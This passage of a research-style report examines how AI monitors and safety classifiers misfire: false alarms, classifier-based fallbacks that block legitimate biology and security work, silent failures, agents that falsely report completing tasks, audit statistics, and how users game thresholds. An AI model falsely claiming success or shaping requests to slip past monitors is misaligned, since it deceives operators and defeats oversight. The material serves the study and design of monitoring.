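Intervening also has drawbacks that the accuracy figures leave out. Each inserted message uses one of the model's limited reasoning steps. The DeepSeek model failed to finish on 8.5% of the clear questions where the monitor fired, compared with 4.5% of the others. Kim and colleagues exclude unfinished answers from accuracy, and counting them as wrong would add about two points to this model's loss of accuracy. The monitor may also interrupt models that would have corrected themselves. On questions where the signal spiked, models answered correctly 62.9% of the time without the monitor and 50.6% with it, though the size of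 this difference is very uncertain.

### Why recalibration did not help

Raising the threshold does not solve this problem. In Qwen-7B, the correct answer about the son produced a higher reading (1.00) than the unsupported inference about the judge (0.79). Any threshold on a single reading that is high enough to avoid intervening on the correct answer would therefore also miss the unsupported inference.

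Kim and colleagues nevertheless searched for better settings on Qwen-7B. An engineer would normally tune CUSUM on data without faults, and set *h* so that false alarms are rare. BBQ provides no such data, because right answers can also produce high readings. The researchers therefore judged each combination of *k* and *h* by its results:

score = accuracy on clear questions − bias rate on ambiguous questions − share of unfinished answers

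The search selected *k* = 0.45 and *h* = 0.30 instead of the default *k* = 0.30 and *h* = 0.45. On new questions, the two settings triggered interventions at the same points and led to the same answers. In both, *k* and *h* add up to 0.75, so a single reading above 0.75 triggers an intervention even when nothing has accumulated from earlier readings. Across all the settings the researchers tried, the firing rate ranged only from 21.8% to 26.6%. This suggests that most readings were either very low or very high, so moving the threshold between them changed little. With the judge's readings, the firing rate varied more, from 8.7% to 34.9%.

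The researchers had to run the model again for each setting because recorded readings show when a different threshold would first have fired, but not what the model would have written afterwards. In the Mistral example, a threshold of 0.50 would have fired after the first step, so the model might never have written the recorded second step. Replaying the readings is therefore enough to compare firing decisions on fixed text, but not to measure how many answers a threshold repairs or spoils.

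### A signal closer to the fault

The judge has a better chance of distinguishing a stereotype from evidence, because it receives the text and the question along with the latest reasoning step. It is instructed to score a step 0 if it relies only on stated evidence and 10 if it relies only on a stereotype. The judge also works on models whose internal probabilities are unavailable. Kim and colleagues tried it on gpt-4o-mini, with 252 clear and 252 ambiguous questions.

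| Intervention | Clear questions right | Ambiguous questions right | Interventions per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 94.0% | 0 |
| Fixed schedule | 82.9% | 95.2% | 1.00 |
| Triggered, gpt-4o-mini as judge | 90.1% | 95.2% | 0.33 |
| Triggered, independent judge | 89.7% | 93.7% | 0.16 |

The judge-based trigger avoided most of the damage that the fixed schedule did to clear answers, partly because it intervened less often. It averaged 0.60 interventions per clear question. If damage were proportional to the number of interventions, a schedule at that rate would have lost about 5.5 points, but the trigger lost only 2.0. The trigger's message also named the suspected problem, while the schedule's was a general reminder to check for unsupported assumptions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better timing from that of better wording.

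The trigger still did not clearly help gpt-4o-mini. The percentages correspond to five fewer correct answers on clear questions and three more on ambiguous ones, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The gain on ambiguous questions also disappeared when an independent judge scored the answers.

The judge intervened ten times as often on clear questions as on ambiguous ones (0.60 against 0.06), although gpt-4o-mini already answered most clear questions correctly. One likely reason is that the model has to name someone when a question is clear, but usually answers an ambiguous question by noting the missing information, which leaves the judge nothing to flag. If so, cases that look like faults still cause false alarms with this signal, but each false alarm does less harm.

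Monitoring reduced accuracy on clear questions more for a weaker model, Qwen-1.5B. It answered about 72% of them correctly with no monitor, about 65% with the judge-based trigger and 55% with the probability-based trigger. On ambiguous questions the judge-based trigger did best, at 69%. It also roughly doubled the number of language model calls per question, from 5.1 to 10.1.

### Requests whose purpose is unknown

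A better judge can help only if the text contains the information needed to decide. For example, Anthropic deliberately stopped many requests to its chat model Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, when it couldn't determine their purpose. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic describes separate classifiers that screen Fable 5's conversations for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier fired, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. At first, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8.

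Many biology requests can serve both good and bad ends. Anthropic points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could substantially help someone trying to build a biological weapon. The company considered the possible harm catastrophic, and under the break-even rule, harm that large justifies acting on a very small suspicion.

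The other reason for starting broad was to release the model sooner. Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could separate harmless biology from dangerous biology reliably enough. Waiting for one would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology, such as programmers.

A request had to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers blocked some requests that Anthropic itself considered probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says the company made it much larger than in any earlier launch. With a larger margin, the classifier misses fewer dangerous requests, and an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that is probably harmless.

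### What the false alarms cost

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct triggers as well as false alarms, so it is not a false-alarm rate and, like the flag rate of Constitutional Classifiers++, is little help in estimating precision. It is also a poor guide to any one user's experience, because a biologist could meet the fallback in nearly every session while most programmers never saw it.

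Soon after the launch, security researchers complained that simple tasks such as analysing code set off the filters, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French developer site Developpez.com. Some considered the restrictions a reason not to use the model. The article describes the filters as based on keywords. Anthropic describes them as AI classifiers, but a trained classifier can also overreact to a topic's vocabulary, as the Gemini probes did on harmless security requests.

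*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a commentary in the AI newsletter Interconnects, describes the visible filters as quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but within Anthropic's rights and consistent with the company's views. It is more critical of safeguards on AI development that users could not see.

Independent benchmarks give a more systematic picture of the false alarms, because test questions are not real attempts to cause harm. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from several testers:

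- Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 still came first, with these answers included.
- Vals AI scored GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in two ways. With Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions, accuracy was 93.18%, the second-best result. With refusals counted as failures, it was 55.56%, which ranked 94th.
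- On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks.

The two GPQA scores differ by 37.6 points. The fallback can raise the score only when Fable 5 refuses a question and Opus 4.8 gets it right, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. Answering an exam question seems unlikely to help an attacker much, so nearly all of these refusals were probably false alarms in the ordinary sense, although some may have been on topics that Anthropic meant to block.

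In the same comparison, the milder intervention was to hand the questions to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them. Opus 4.8 was good enough at these questions to recover almost all of the performance lost to refusals. It was a weaker substitute on long agent tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, and runs in which Opus 4.8 took over passed 17.6%. The two groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

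Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. An average over many subjects can thus hide a gate that makes a model nearly useless in one of them.

### Narrowing the classifiers

Anthropic revised the classifiers several times, and not always in the direction of fewer false alarms.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with broad classifiers | Fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions |
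| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging |
| 7 August | Anthropic announces a retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 replaces Fable 5.1 | About 55% fewer blocks overall |

The July change followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards. The US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic withdrew it until the government lifted them. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Yet the technique had produced only routine defensive work, which less capable models could also do. Anthropic accepted more interruptions for ordinary programmers to close a gap in the safety margin.

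For the August change, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which biology content the classifier should block, and described harmless uses in more detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help users with laboratory results, symptoms, biology lessons and more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

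If the mix of requests stayed the same, an 85% reduction in biology fallbacks means that the new classifier allows at least 85 of every 100 requests that previously triggered one. This fits Anthropic's description of the first version as very broad. The company says it verified that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate, so the announcement doesn't show how much detection the new classifier lost, if any.

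False alarms still lowered performance in the next version. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same model, but Kelly, on the vendor Waxell's blog, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that fired on unrelated tasks.

In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 made about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If these two categories made up nearly all the blocks, an overall reduction of 55% implies that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

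Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. If so, the improvement came from better discrimination and not just a looser threshold, but a fall in blocks alone can't show this. Kelly makes the related point, about the earlier loosening of the safeguards, that fewer interruptions also mean less of whatever screening they provided, and that the companies using the model don't control the setting.

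The loss in performance on at least one benchmark is now small. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page, gives 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research. This is a different test from Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

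### Cases that no threshold can settle

Better training can reduce false alarms on correct cases that look like faults, because these cases differ from real faults in some way that a classifier can learn. Training can't separate two requests with identical text and context, because both receive the same score and any threshold will stop both or allow both.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model to find the flaws in the same piece of software, and 990 of them want to fix the flaws while 10 want to exploit them. Each request has a 1% chance of being malicious, and a perfectly calibrated classifier would assign that probability to all 1,000. Blocking every request would stop the 10 attackers, but also the 990 people trying to fix the software.

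Informed people can also agree on that 1% and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a block always prevents the harm of a malicious request and always denies a legitimate user the answer. Someone who considers a missed attack 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken block should block whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 0.1%, while someone who considers it 20 times as bad should block only above about 4.8%. At 1%, they reach opposite decisions even though both apply the break-even rule correctly, and more accurate scores would not resolve their disagreement.

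People may disagree about which blocks are errors. Suppose a classifier flags 100 biology requests, of which 5 are clearly harmful, 60 concern virology or toxicology, and 35 are plainly harmless. Anthropic's rules deliberately cover dual-use research, so under them only the 35 harmless requests are false alarms. A virologist who regards the 60 as legitimate work would count 95. A published false-alarm rate therefore means little without the rules used to define a false alarm.

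The same disagreement affects training. If half of a group of experts would label a request harmful and half harmless, a classifier that predicts their labels well gives it a score near 0.5. More labels from the same experts make that score more precise but don't move it away from 0.5, so whether the request is classified as harmful depends on where the threshold is set.

### Context, verified users and milder interventions

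More context can separate cases that otherwise look the same. In BBQ, adding one sentence can make an answer correct that would otherwise be an unsupported guess. In coding agents, stating the limits of a request reduced both missed violations and mistaken blocks. Context helps less when someone lies about it. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

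Additional context can also cause false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories, so a document the user didn't write can trigger a fallback. The original request stays in the conversation and may trigger another fallback if the user switches back to Fable.

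Verification adds evidence about the person, which the text of a request can't provide. Suppose 700 of the 990 defenders in the example verify their identity and work, and no attacker manages to. The system can let those 700 through. Of the remaining 300 people, 10 are attackers, so the chance of an attack in this group rises from 1% to 3.3%, and blocking the group affects 290 defenders instead of 990. But anyone who can't obtain verification, such as an independent researcher, may face a stricter gate than before, and an attacker who obtains it faces a weaker one.

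Anthropic offers this route to organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, which can apply for access to Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A company can also restrict the task instead of checking the user. Pogorelec reports that business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed.

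When a case remains uncertain, a milder intervention does less harm if it is mistaken. A refusal gives a legitimate user no answer, whereas falling back to a weaker model usually provides a useful one. The safety of the fallback depends on the weaker model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Fallback therefore works best where the danger comes from abilities that only the stronger model has.

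A mild intervention can also do harm. The general reminder in the BBQ experiment did not block anything or specify which answer gpt-4o-mini should give, but accuracy on clear questions still fell by more than nine points.

A clarifying question works best when the user has the missing information and no reason to lie about it. For example, a user who asks which of two people was forgetful may be able to supply the sentence that settles it. Asking why a user wants to know a program's flaws is less useful, because an attacker can claim to be a defender. The system would do better to ask for something it can check, such as proof that the user controls the program.

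## Failures that set off no trigger

A silent failure is a faulty output that shows none of the signs a monitor checks for. It leaves nothing in the alarm log, so the operator has to look for it some other way.

### Confident errors and unfamiliar errors

An uncertainty trigger is useless if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. A more sensitive threshold would then catch more errors, but it would flag correct answers at the same rate.

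*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) found little to distinguish wrong answers from right ones in the small language model that Apple lets app developers use on its devices. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% and separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.47, no better than chance. The study also collected 3,019 short answers that the model gave with high confidence, of which 2,161 were wrong. A classifier trained on 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability and hedging words, reached an AUROC of only 0.55. Hedging was about as uninformative in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), where 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56.

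Asking the same question several times catches some of these failures. When Pandey and colleagues sampled five answers and withheld those that disagreed, confidently invented answers to questions with a false premise fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. On factual questions, the accuracy of the remaining answers rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but the system answered only 28.2% of the questions.

Sampling a model repeatedly doesn't reveal a mistake it makes every time. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested questions whose answers depended on a word's local meaning, which the model had not been given. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, disagreement among ten answers had an AUROC of 0.62 overall and 0.56 for common words with a new meaning, probably because the model kept applying the usual one. A second model may not share the first one's mistake, though adding models can't supply a definition that none of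 them has seen. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that disagreement between models flagged some wrong answers that a single model repeated with little variation.

A feature trigger can miss errors that don't resemble the examples the developers trained it on. If such an error shifts the activations by *δ*, the score of a linear probe with weights *w* changes by *w*·*δ*, which is zero when the shift is at right angles to *w*. The error may still be obvious in directions the probe doesn't measure.

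*ActProbe* (2026) shows that detectors that read a robot model's hidden states worked on the tasks they were trained for. On new tasks, they either caught far fewer failures or raised far more false alarms.

One way around this is to learn what successful runs look like and flag anything unusual, which requires no examples of failure. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tried this on customer-service agents. They recorded the activations just before each step of successful runs and calculated the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of every dimension. The score of a new step with activation *h* is

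*z* = √(average over all dimensions of ((*h* − *μ*)/*σ*)²)

and a run's score is that of its most unusual step. The AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.716 for simply counting steps. For failures in which no tool had returned an error, it fell to 0.624. With the threshold set to flag 10% of good runs, only 25% of alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. The agent was also weak, with 596 failures in 660 runs, so a stronger agent's failures may look different.

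### How long to watch

A monitor can also miss a failure by measuring uncertainty over the wrong part of the answer. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two patterns. In committed failures, the model settles on a wrong approach early, and its uncertainty up to that point predicts failure better than its uncertainty over the whole solution. In persistent failures, signs that help predict failure keep accumulating until the end.

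The researchers had each model attempt a problem once and calculated five measures of uncertainty for every token, including entropy and margin. They took the average and maximum of each measure over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and over the whole solution. They removed everything after the final answer because failed solutions tend to be longer, and length alone could otherwise reveal the failure. A simple classifier predicted failure from the ten numbers from each segment.

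They scored the predictions by PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against the share of failures caught. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 but a PR-AUC equal to the failure rate, so PR-AUC scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable. The relevant test here is whether the score for an early part of the solution exceeds the score for the whole.

The researchers found the committed pattern in 14 cases and the persistent pattern in 9. A case is one model on one dataset, except that they split Gemma 4 31B's MATH-500 results into four difficulty levels.

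| Dataset | Committed | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen3.5-2B, Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3.5-122B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B (three easier levels) | Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B (hardest level) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o | Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-122B, GPT-OSS-20B |
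| LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3.5-122B |

Most of the models appear in both columns, so the pattern depends on the combination of model and task. For Gemma on LiveCodeBench, PR-AUC fell from 0.43 after 256 tokens to 0.37 for the whole solution. For GPT-4o on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 after 128 tokens to 0.52 after 512 and 0.55 at the end.

Averaging can dilute an early signal, as it did for the Gemini probe that missed attacks in long prompts. Suppose a failing solution has 30 tokens near the start with an entropy of 2 bits each, while all its other tokens have 0.2 bits. Over the first 256 tokens, the average is 0.41 bits, about twice that of a solution without the uncertain tokens. Over 2,000 tokens, the average is 0.23 bits, only slightly above the 0.2 bits of a solution without them.

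A monitor should store its early score separately so that later tokens don't dilute it, and keep scoring until the solution ends in case the failure is persistent. Storing both scores takes almost no computation. To decide how much weight to give each, the operator needs a sample of solutions marked right or wrong, from the same model and the same kind of task. Thoria and colleagues classify sets of solutions, so a single solution isn't enough to tell which pattern applies.

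The choice may matter less than the two categories suggest. Across the 14 committed cases, the best early window improved PR-AUC by an average of only 0.013, and for most of them the confidence interval included zero. The early window did better in all 14, but the category is defined that way. The researchers also picked the best of up to six windows, which by itself tends to make early windows look better.

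Thoria and colleagues also argue that repeated sampling can't reveal committed failures, because the model reaches the same wrong answer each time. Their test offers little support for this claim. On GPQA Diamond, agreement among 15 answers predicted failure much better than uncertainty within one answer (PR-AUC of about 0.78 versus 0.42). This was also true for Gemma, the only committed case of the three they tested. Adding the uncertainty measures to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.03 to 0.05, a gain that could be due to chance.

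### Agents that report success after failing

An agent can also fail and then report that it succeeded. A customer asks an airline's agent for a refund, and the agent replies that it has sent $686 to the customer's card, but the database has no record of a refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success. The customer has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive.

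Advani examined 9,876 recorded runs by models from eight families on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Oh and colleagues tested uncertainty signals. A program checks each run by comparing the final database with the one a correct solution would produce. The models failed in 1,730 runs and claimed to have finished the task in 616 of those.

| Domain | Failed runs | Share with a false claim of success |
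|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 895 | 48% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check independently whether the agent's fix worked, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. But this is one domain with only 15 false successes, and it also differs from the other two in other ways. The rate varied widely by model too, with false success making up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned about why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

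Many operators would use a language model as a judge to find such runs. Advani tested five judges with five kinds of prompt, including one that listed criteria to verify and one that removed the agent's closing message. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones. Giving judges the benchmark's description of the correct solution didn't raise the best score.

The judges treated confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished. Such language does little to distinguish false successes from real ones, because real successes also end with messages such as "your refund has been processed". It is misleading when false successes are compared with honest failures. Three of the judges could recognise failure when the agent admitted it, but false successes contain no such admission. On a scale from 0 to 1, these judges rated the likelihood of failure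 0.27–0.36 higher for runs in which the agent admitted failure than for runs in which it falsely claimed success.

Closing language isn't the whole explanation, since removing the last message helped four of the five judges only modestly. AppWorld, a benchmark where agents use everyday apps through code, had no closing messages, and the best judge still reached only 0.54. There the judges tended to take a long series of actions as a sign of success, even if the agent had only looked up information and changed nothing. The judge that Naagarajan and Streif tested erred in the other direction, calling 99% of runs failures.

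A much simpler detector did better. It counts words and pairs of adjacent words in the agent's messages, gives more weight to rarer ones, and learns from labelled runs which of them accompany false success. On tasks that were not in its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to 0.69. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, it rose back to 0.83.

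Advani's labelling method may overstate this detector's performance. A failed run counted as false success if its closing message contained phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" and no admission of failure. Advani didn't select the real successes by their wording, so the detector could partly learn the labelling rule. Neither removing the 30 most important words and word pairs nor leaving out the closing message changed the result much. However, Advani ran these checks on a random split, in which the same tasks appeared in training and testing, so the detector may have recognised tasks on which agents often fail.

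Advani also reports that when each flagged 10% of runs, the detector caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. These figures aren't comparable. Judging from the published precision, false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test cases but about 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of its cases. AUROC is the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on that share. Half of the detector's alarms at this setting were false, and Advani recommends using it to choose which runs a person should review, not letting it act on its own.

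### Silent failures in one production agent

Benchmarks include an answer key, so researchers can count silent failures as soon as the runs end. In a working system, a failure may go unnoticed for weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising news and notes, and sends the results to a messaging app. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks of its configuration, and nearly all kept passing during most of the failures.

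| Category | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating environment | 1 | Standard tools on the live computer behaved differently from those on the development machine |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Errors hidden or stripped of their cause | 5 | 67 checks ran empty code for months and always passed |
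| Errors turned into false content | 4 | A language model turned error messages into a report about an industry crisis |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A backup failed for 60 days because the operating system denied access to the disk |

The invented crisis began with one malformed character in some scraped text:

1. The character broke a request to a language model, and the server returned an error.
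2. A logging function wrote the error message into the channel that carried data to the next step.
3. The software stored the error messages as if they were summaries of notes.
4. A second language model, instructed to find common themes, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models).
5. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as part of a routine digest.

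An uncertainty trigger on the second model might well not have fired, because the fault was in the text the model received, and summarising that text was an ordinary task. Wu's main fix was to send diagnostic messages to a separate channel, which broke the chain at the second step.

The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of them, typically because a digest seemed shallow or had not arrived. Automated tests caught almost none, partly because a fault that a test caught at once never became a silent failure. Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. In 12 of the 15, no existing check covered that kind of cause.

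An empty alarm log can mean that the system has no faults or that the monitor is broken. Wu found the 67 empty checks by planting a fault that a new check should have caught but missed. Operators can test any trigger this way, but the test measures misses only for the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

The percentages describe one system with one unusually attentive owner, so they may not hold elsewhere. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped build the system, assigned the categories, and no independent reviewer checked them. Claude also drafted the paper. Most importantly, the collection contains only failures that someone found. Failures still undetected when collection ended are missing, and they could include the longest-lasting ones.

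### Auditing the cases that did not fire

Random audits can put a limit on the failures that nobody has found. The operator picks cases at random from those on which the monitor stayed silent, and a reviewer checks each one thoroughly. Let *q* be the share of silent cases that are faulty. The chance that *n* randomly chosen cases contain no fault is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives approximately

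*q* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true share were higher than this, an audit would have less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and credit the formula to Hanley. It works well for *n* above about 30.

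If reviewers find no faults in 3,000 silent cases, the operator can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of silent cases are faulty. Across a million silent cases, that allows up to about 1,000 undetected faults. This may be acceptable if each fault is a clumsy sentence, but not if each is a deleted database.

One fault in 3,000 cases raises the limit considerably, to about 0.16% (roughly 1,600 per million), and two faults raise it to about 0.21%.

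The miss rate is the share of all faults that the monitor misses, so it can be high even when few silent cases are faulty. Suppose the monitor also caught 400 faults while staying silent on the million cases. If it missed between zero and 1,000 faults, its miss rate would be between 0% and 71%. To establish that the rate is at most 17%, the figure Anthropic measured for auto mode, the operator would have to show that the monitor missed no more than about 82 faults in the million silent cases. That would take an audit of roughly 37,000 of those cases that found no faults.

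The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. Reviewers who read only the transcript may approve a false success for the same reason the judges did, so reviewers also need access to the database or the finished files. At five minutes per case, an audit of 3,000 cases takes 250 hours.

Operators can save some of that time by sampling more heavily where a fault would do the most harm, such as among payments and deletions. They then have to calculate a separate limit for each group, because a pooled figure would no longer describe the traffic as a whole. Auditing only the cases that scored just below the threshold can show whether the threshold is too high, but it can miss confident or unfamiliar errors, which may have some of the lowest scores. Operators also have to repeat the audit after changing the model or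 the monitor, or when users begin making different kinds of request.

### Checking the outcome instead of the text

When an action leaves a record, software can check the result directly. If the agent claims to have issued a refund, the software can look for a refund of that amount on that order. This check doesn't depend on how confident the agent sounds or on whether anyone has seen the same kind of failure before. It can also run on every case, so it complements random audits.

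| Fault | Check of the text | Check of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports a refund that doesn't exist | Often misses it, because the message looks like a real success | Catches it by looking for the refund |
| The agent refunds the wrong order and reports this accurately | Can catch it if the request identifies the right order | Catches it only if the software knows which order was right |
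| The agent skips a required identity check, then makes the correct change | Can catch it if the transcript shows each step | Misses it if the final state is correct |
| The agent gives a wrong fact in conversation | Can catch it with an outside source | Has no changed record to inspect |

An outcome check is harder to build in production than in a benchmark. τ²-bench includes the correct final state for every task, while a company usually knows only what the customer asked for and what the agent claims to have done. Comparing the claim with the record exposes false success, but not a wrong action that the agent reports truthfully.

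Even when an answer key confirms that the final state is correct, the run that produced it can be faulty. Cao and colleagues, whose work Advani cites, found that 27–78% of the reported successes on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, violated the required procedure. In programming, the usual outcome check is a set of tests, which cover only what their author specified. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent systems and confirmed 170 silent failures, a category centred on code that passes its tests but isn't secure.

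The specification can also be wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench describes a cleaned set of airline tasks that leaves out flawed ones, including tasks with past dates that made the requested action impossible. If the answer key is faulty, an outcome check can mark a sensible refusal as a failure.

Outcome checks need to report when they could not get the data. While the backup in Wu's system was failing, the operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the software recorded as normal. A refund check with the same flaw could treat a failed database query as proof that nothing was wrong. It should return "found", "not found" or "could not check", and an operator who wants it to fail closed can treat "could not check" as an alarm.

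The check runs after the action, so it can prompt the agent to retry a refund that didn't go through, but it can't restore a deleted branch that nobody saved. For irreversible actions, the agent can work on a copy or show the planned change, so that the software can check the result before it becomes permanent.

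## How users, models and operators adapt to a trigger

A trigger's error rates can change after deployment, even if the operator doesn't change the monitor. Users learn which requests get through, and training can favour model behaviour that doesn't set off the trigger. The operator's targets can also lead it to move the threshold in the wrong direction.

### Users who change their requests

Researchers study this problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which one player publishes a classifier and the other can then alter their own data to get a better result. The second player does so only if the gain outweighs the effort or expense. In one example, a school admits students partly by the number of books in a student's home, because that number correlates with success. Parents who know the rule can buy books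 that nobody reads, which doesn't help the child learn.

Suppose a monitor stops every request that scores at or above a threshold. Getting a request through is worth *G* to the user, and lowering its score by one point costs them *c*. The user then gains by lowering the score if the request is less than *G*/*c* points above the threshold. If *G* is $20 and *c* is $2, this applies to requests less than 10 points above it.

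The following invented figures describe 10,000 requests before anyone adapts:

| Original score | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 5 | 9,400 |
| 60–70 | 10 | 300 |
| 70–80 | 25 | 150 |
| Above 80 | 60 | 50 |

If only the harmful users adapt, the results are:

| Situation | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 70, nobody adapts | 85 | 200 | 30% |
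| Threshold 70, harmful users adapt | 60 | 200 | 23% |
| Threshold 60, harmful users adapt | 85 | 500 | 15% |

To restore the original protection, the operator has to lower the threshold by *G*/*c*, or 10 points. This catches the 25 lost requests again but also stops 300 more harmless ones. The lower threshold is worth using only if the intervention breaks even at a harm rate below 25/325, or about 8%.

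Harmless users can adapt too. With the threshold at 60, those who originally scored 60–70 could avoid a false alarm by changing their requests, at an average cost of $10 each if their scores are evenly spread. If all 300 did so, false alarms would fall from 500 to 200, but these users would together spend $3,000 to get what they were entitled to anyway.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this kind of cost the social burden, defined as the average minimum cost that people who deserve to pass would have to bear to pass. Under fairly broad assumptions, they prove that an institution can't gain accuracy from a stricter threshold without raising this burden. The burden can also fall hardest on disadvantaged groups. They recommend weighing accuracy against this burden and choosing a threshold between one that ignores adaptation and one that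 fully offsets it.

The operator can instead raise the cost of lowering the score. If *c* were $4 instead of $2, the band would shrink to 5 points. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a spam message with a link to malicious software. The spammer can't remove the link without defeating the purpose of the message, so a filter that looks for the link is harder to game than one that looks for particular words.

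### Users who switch the monitor off

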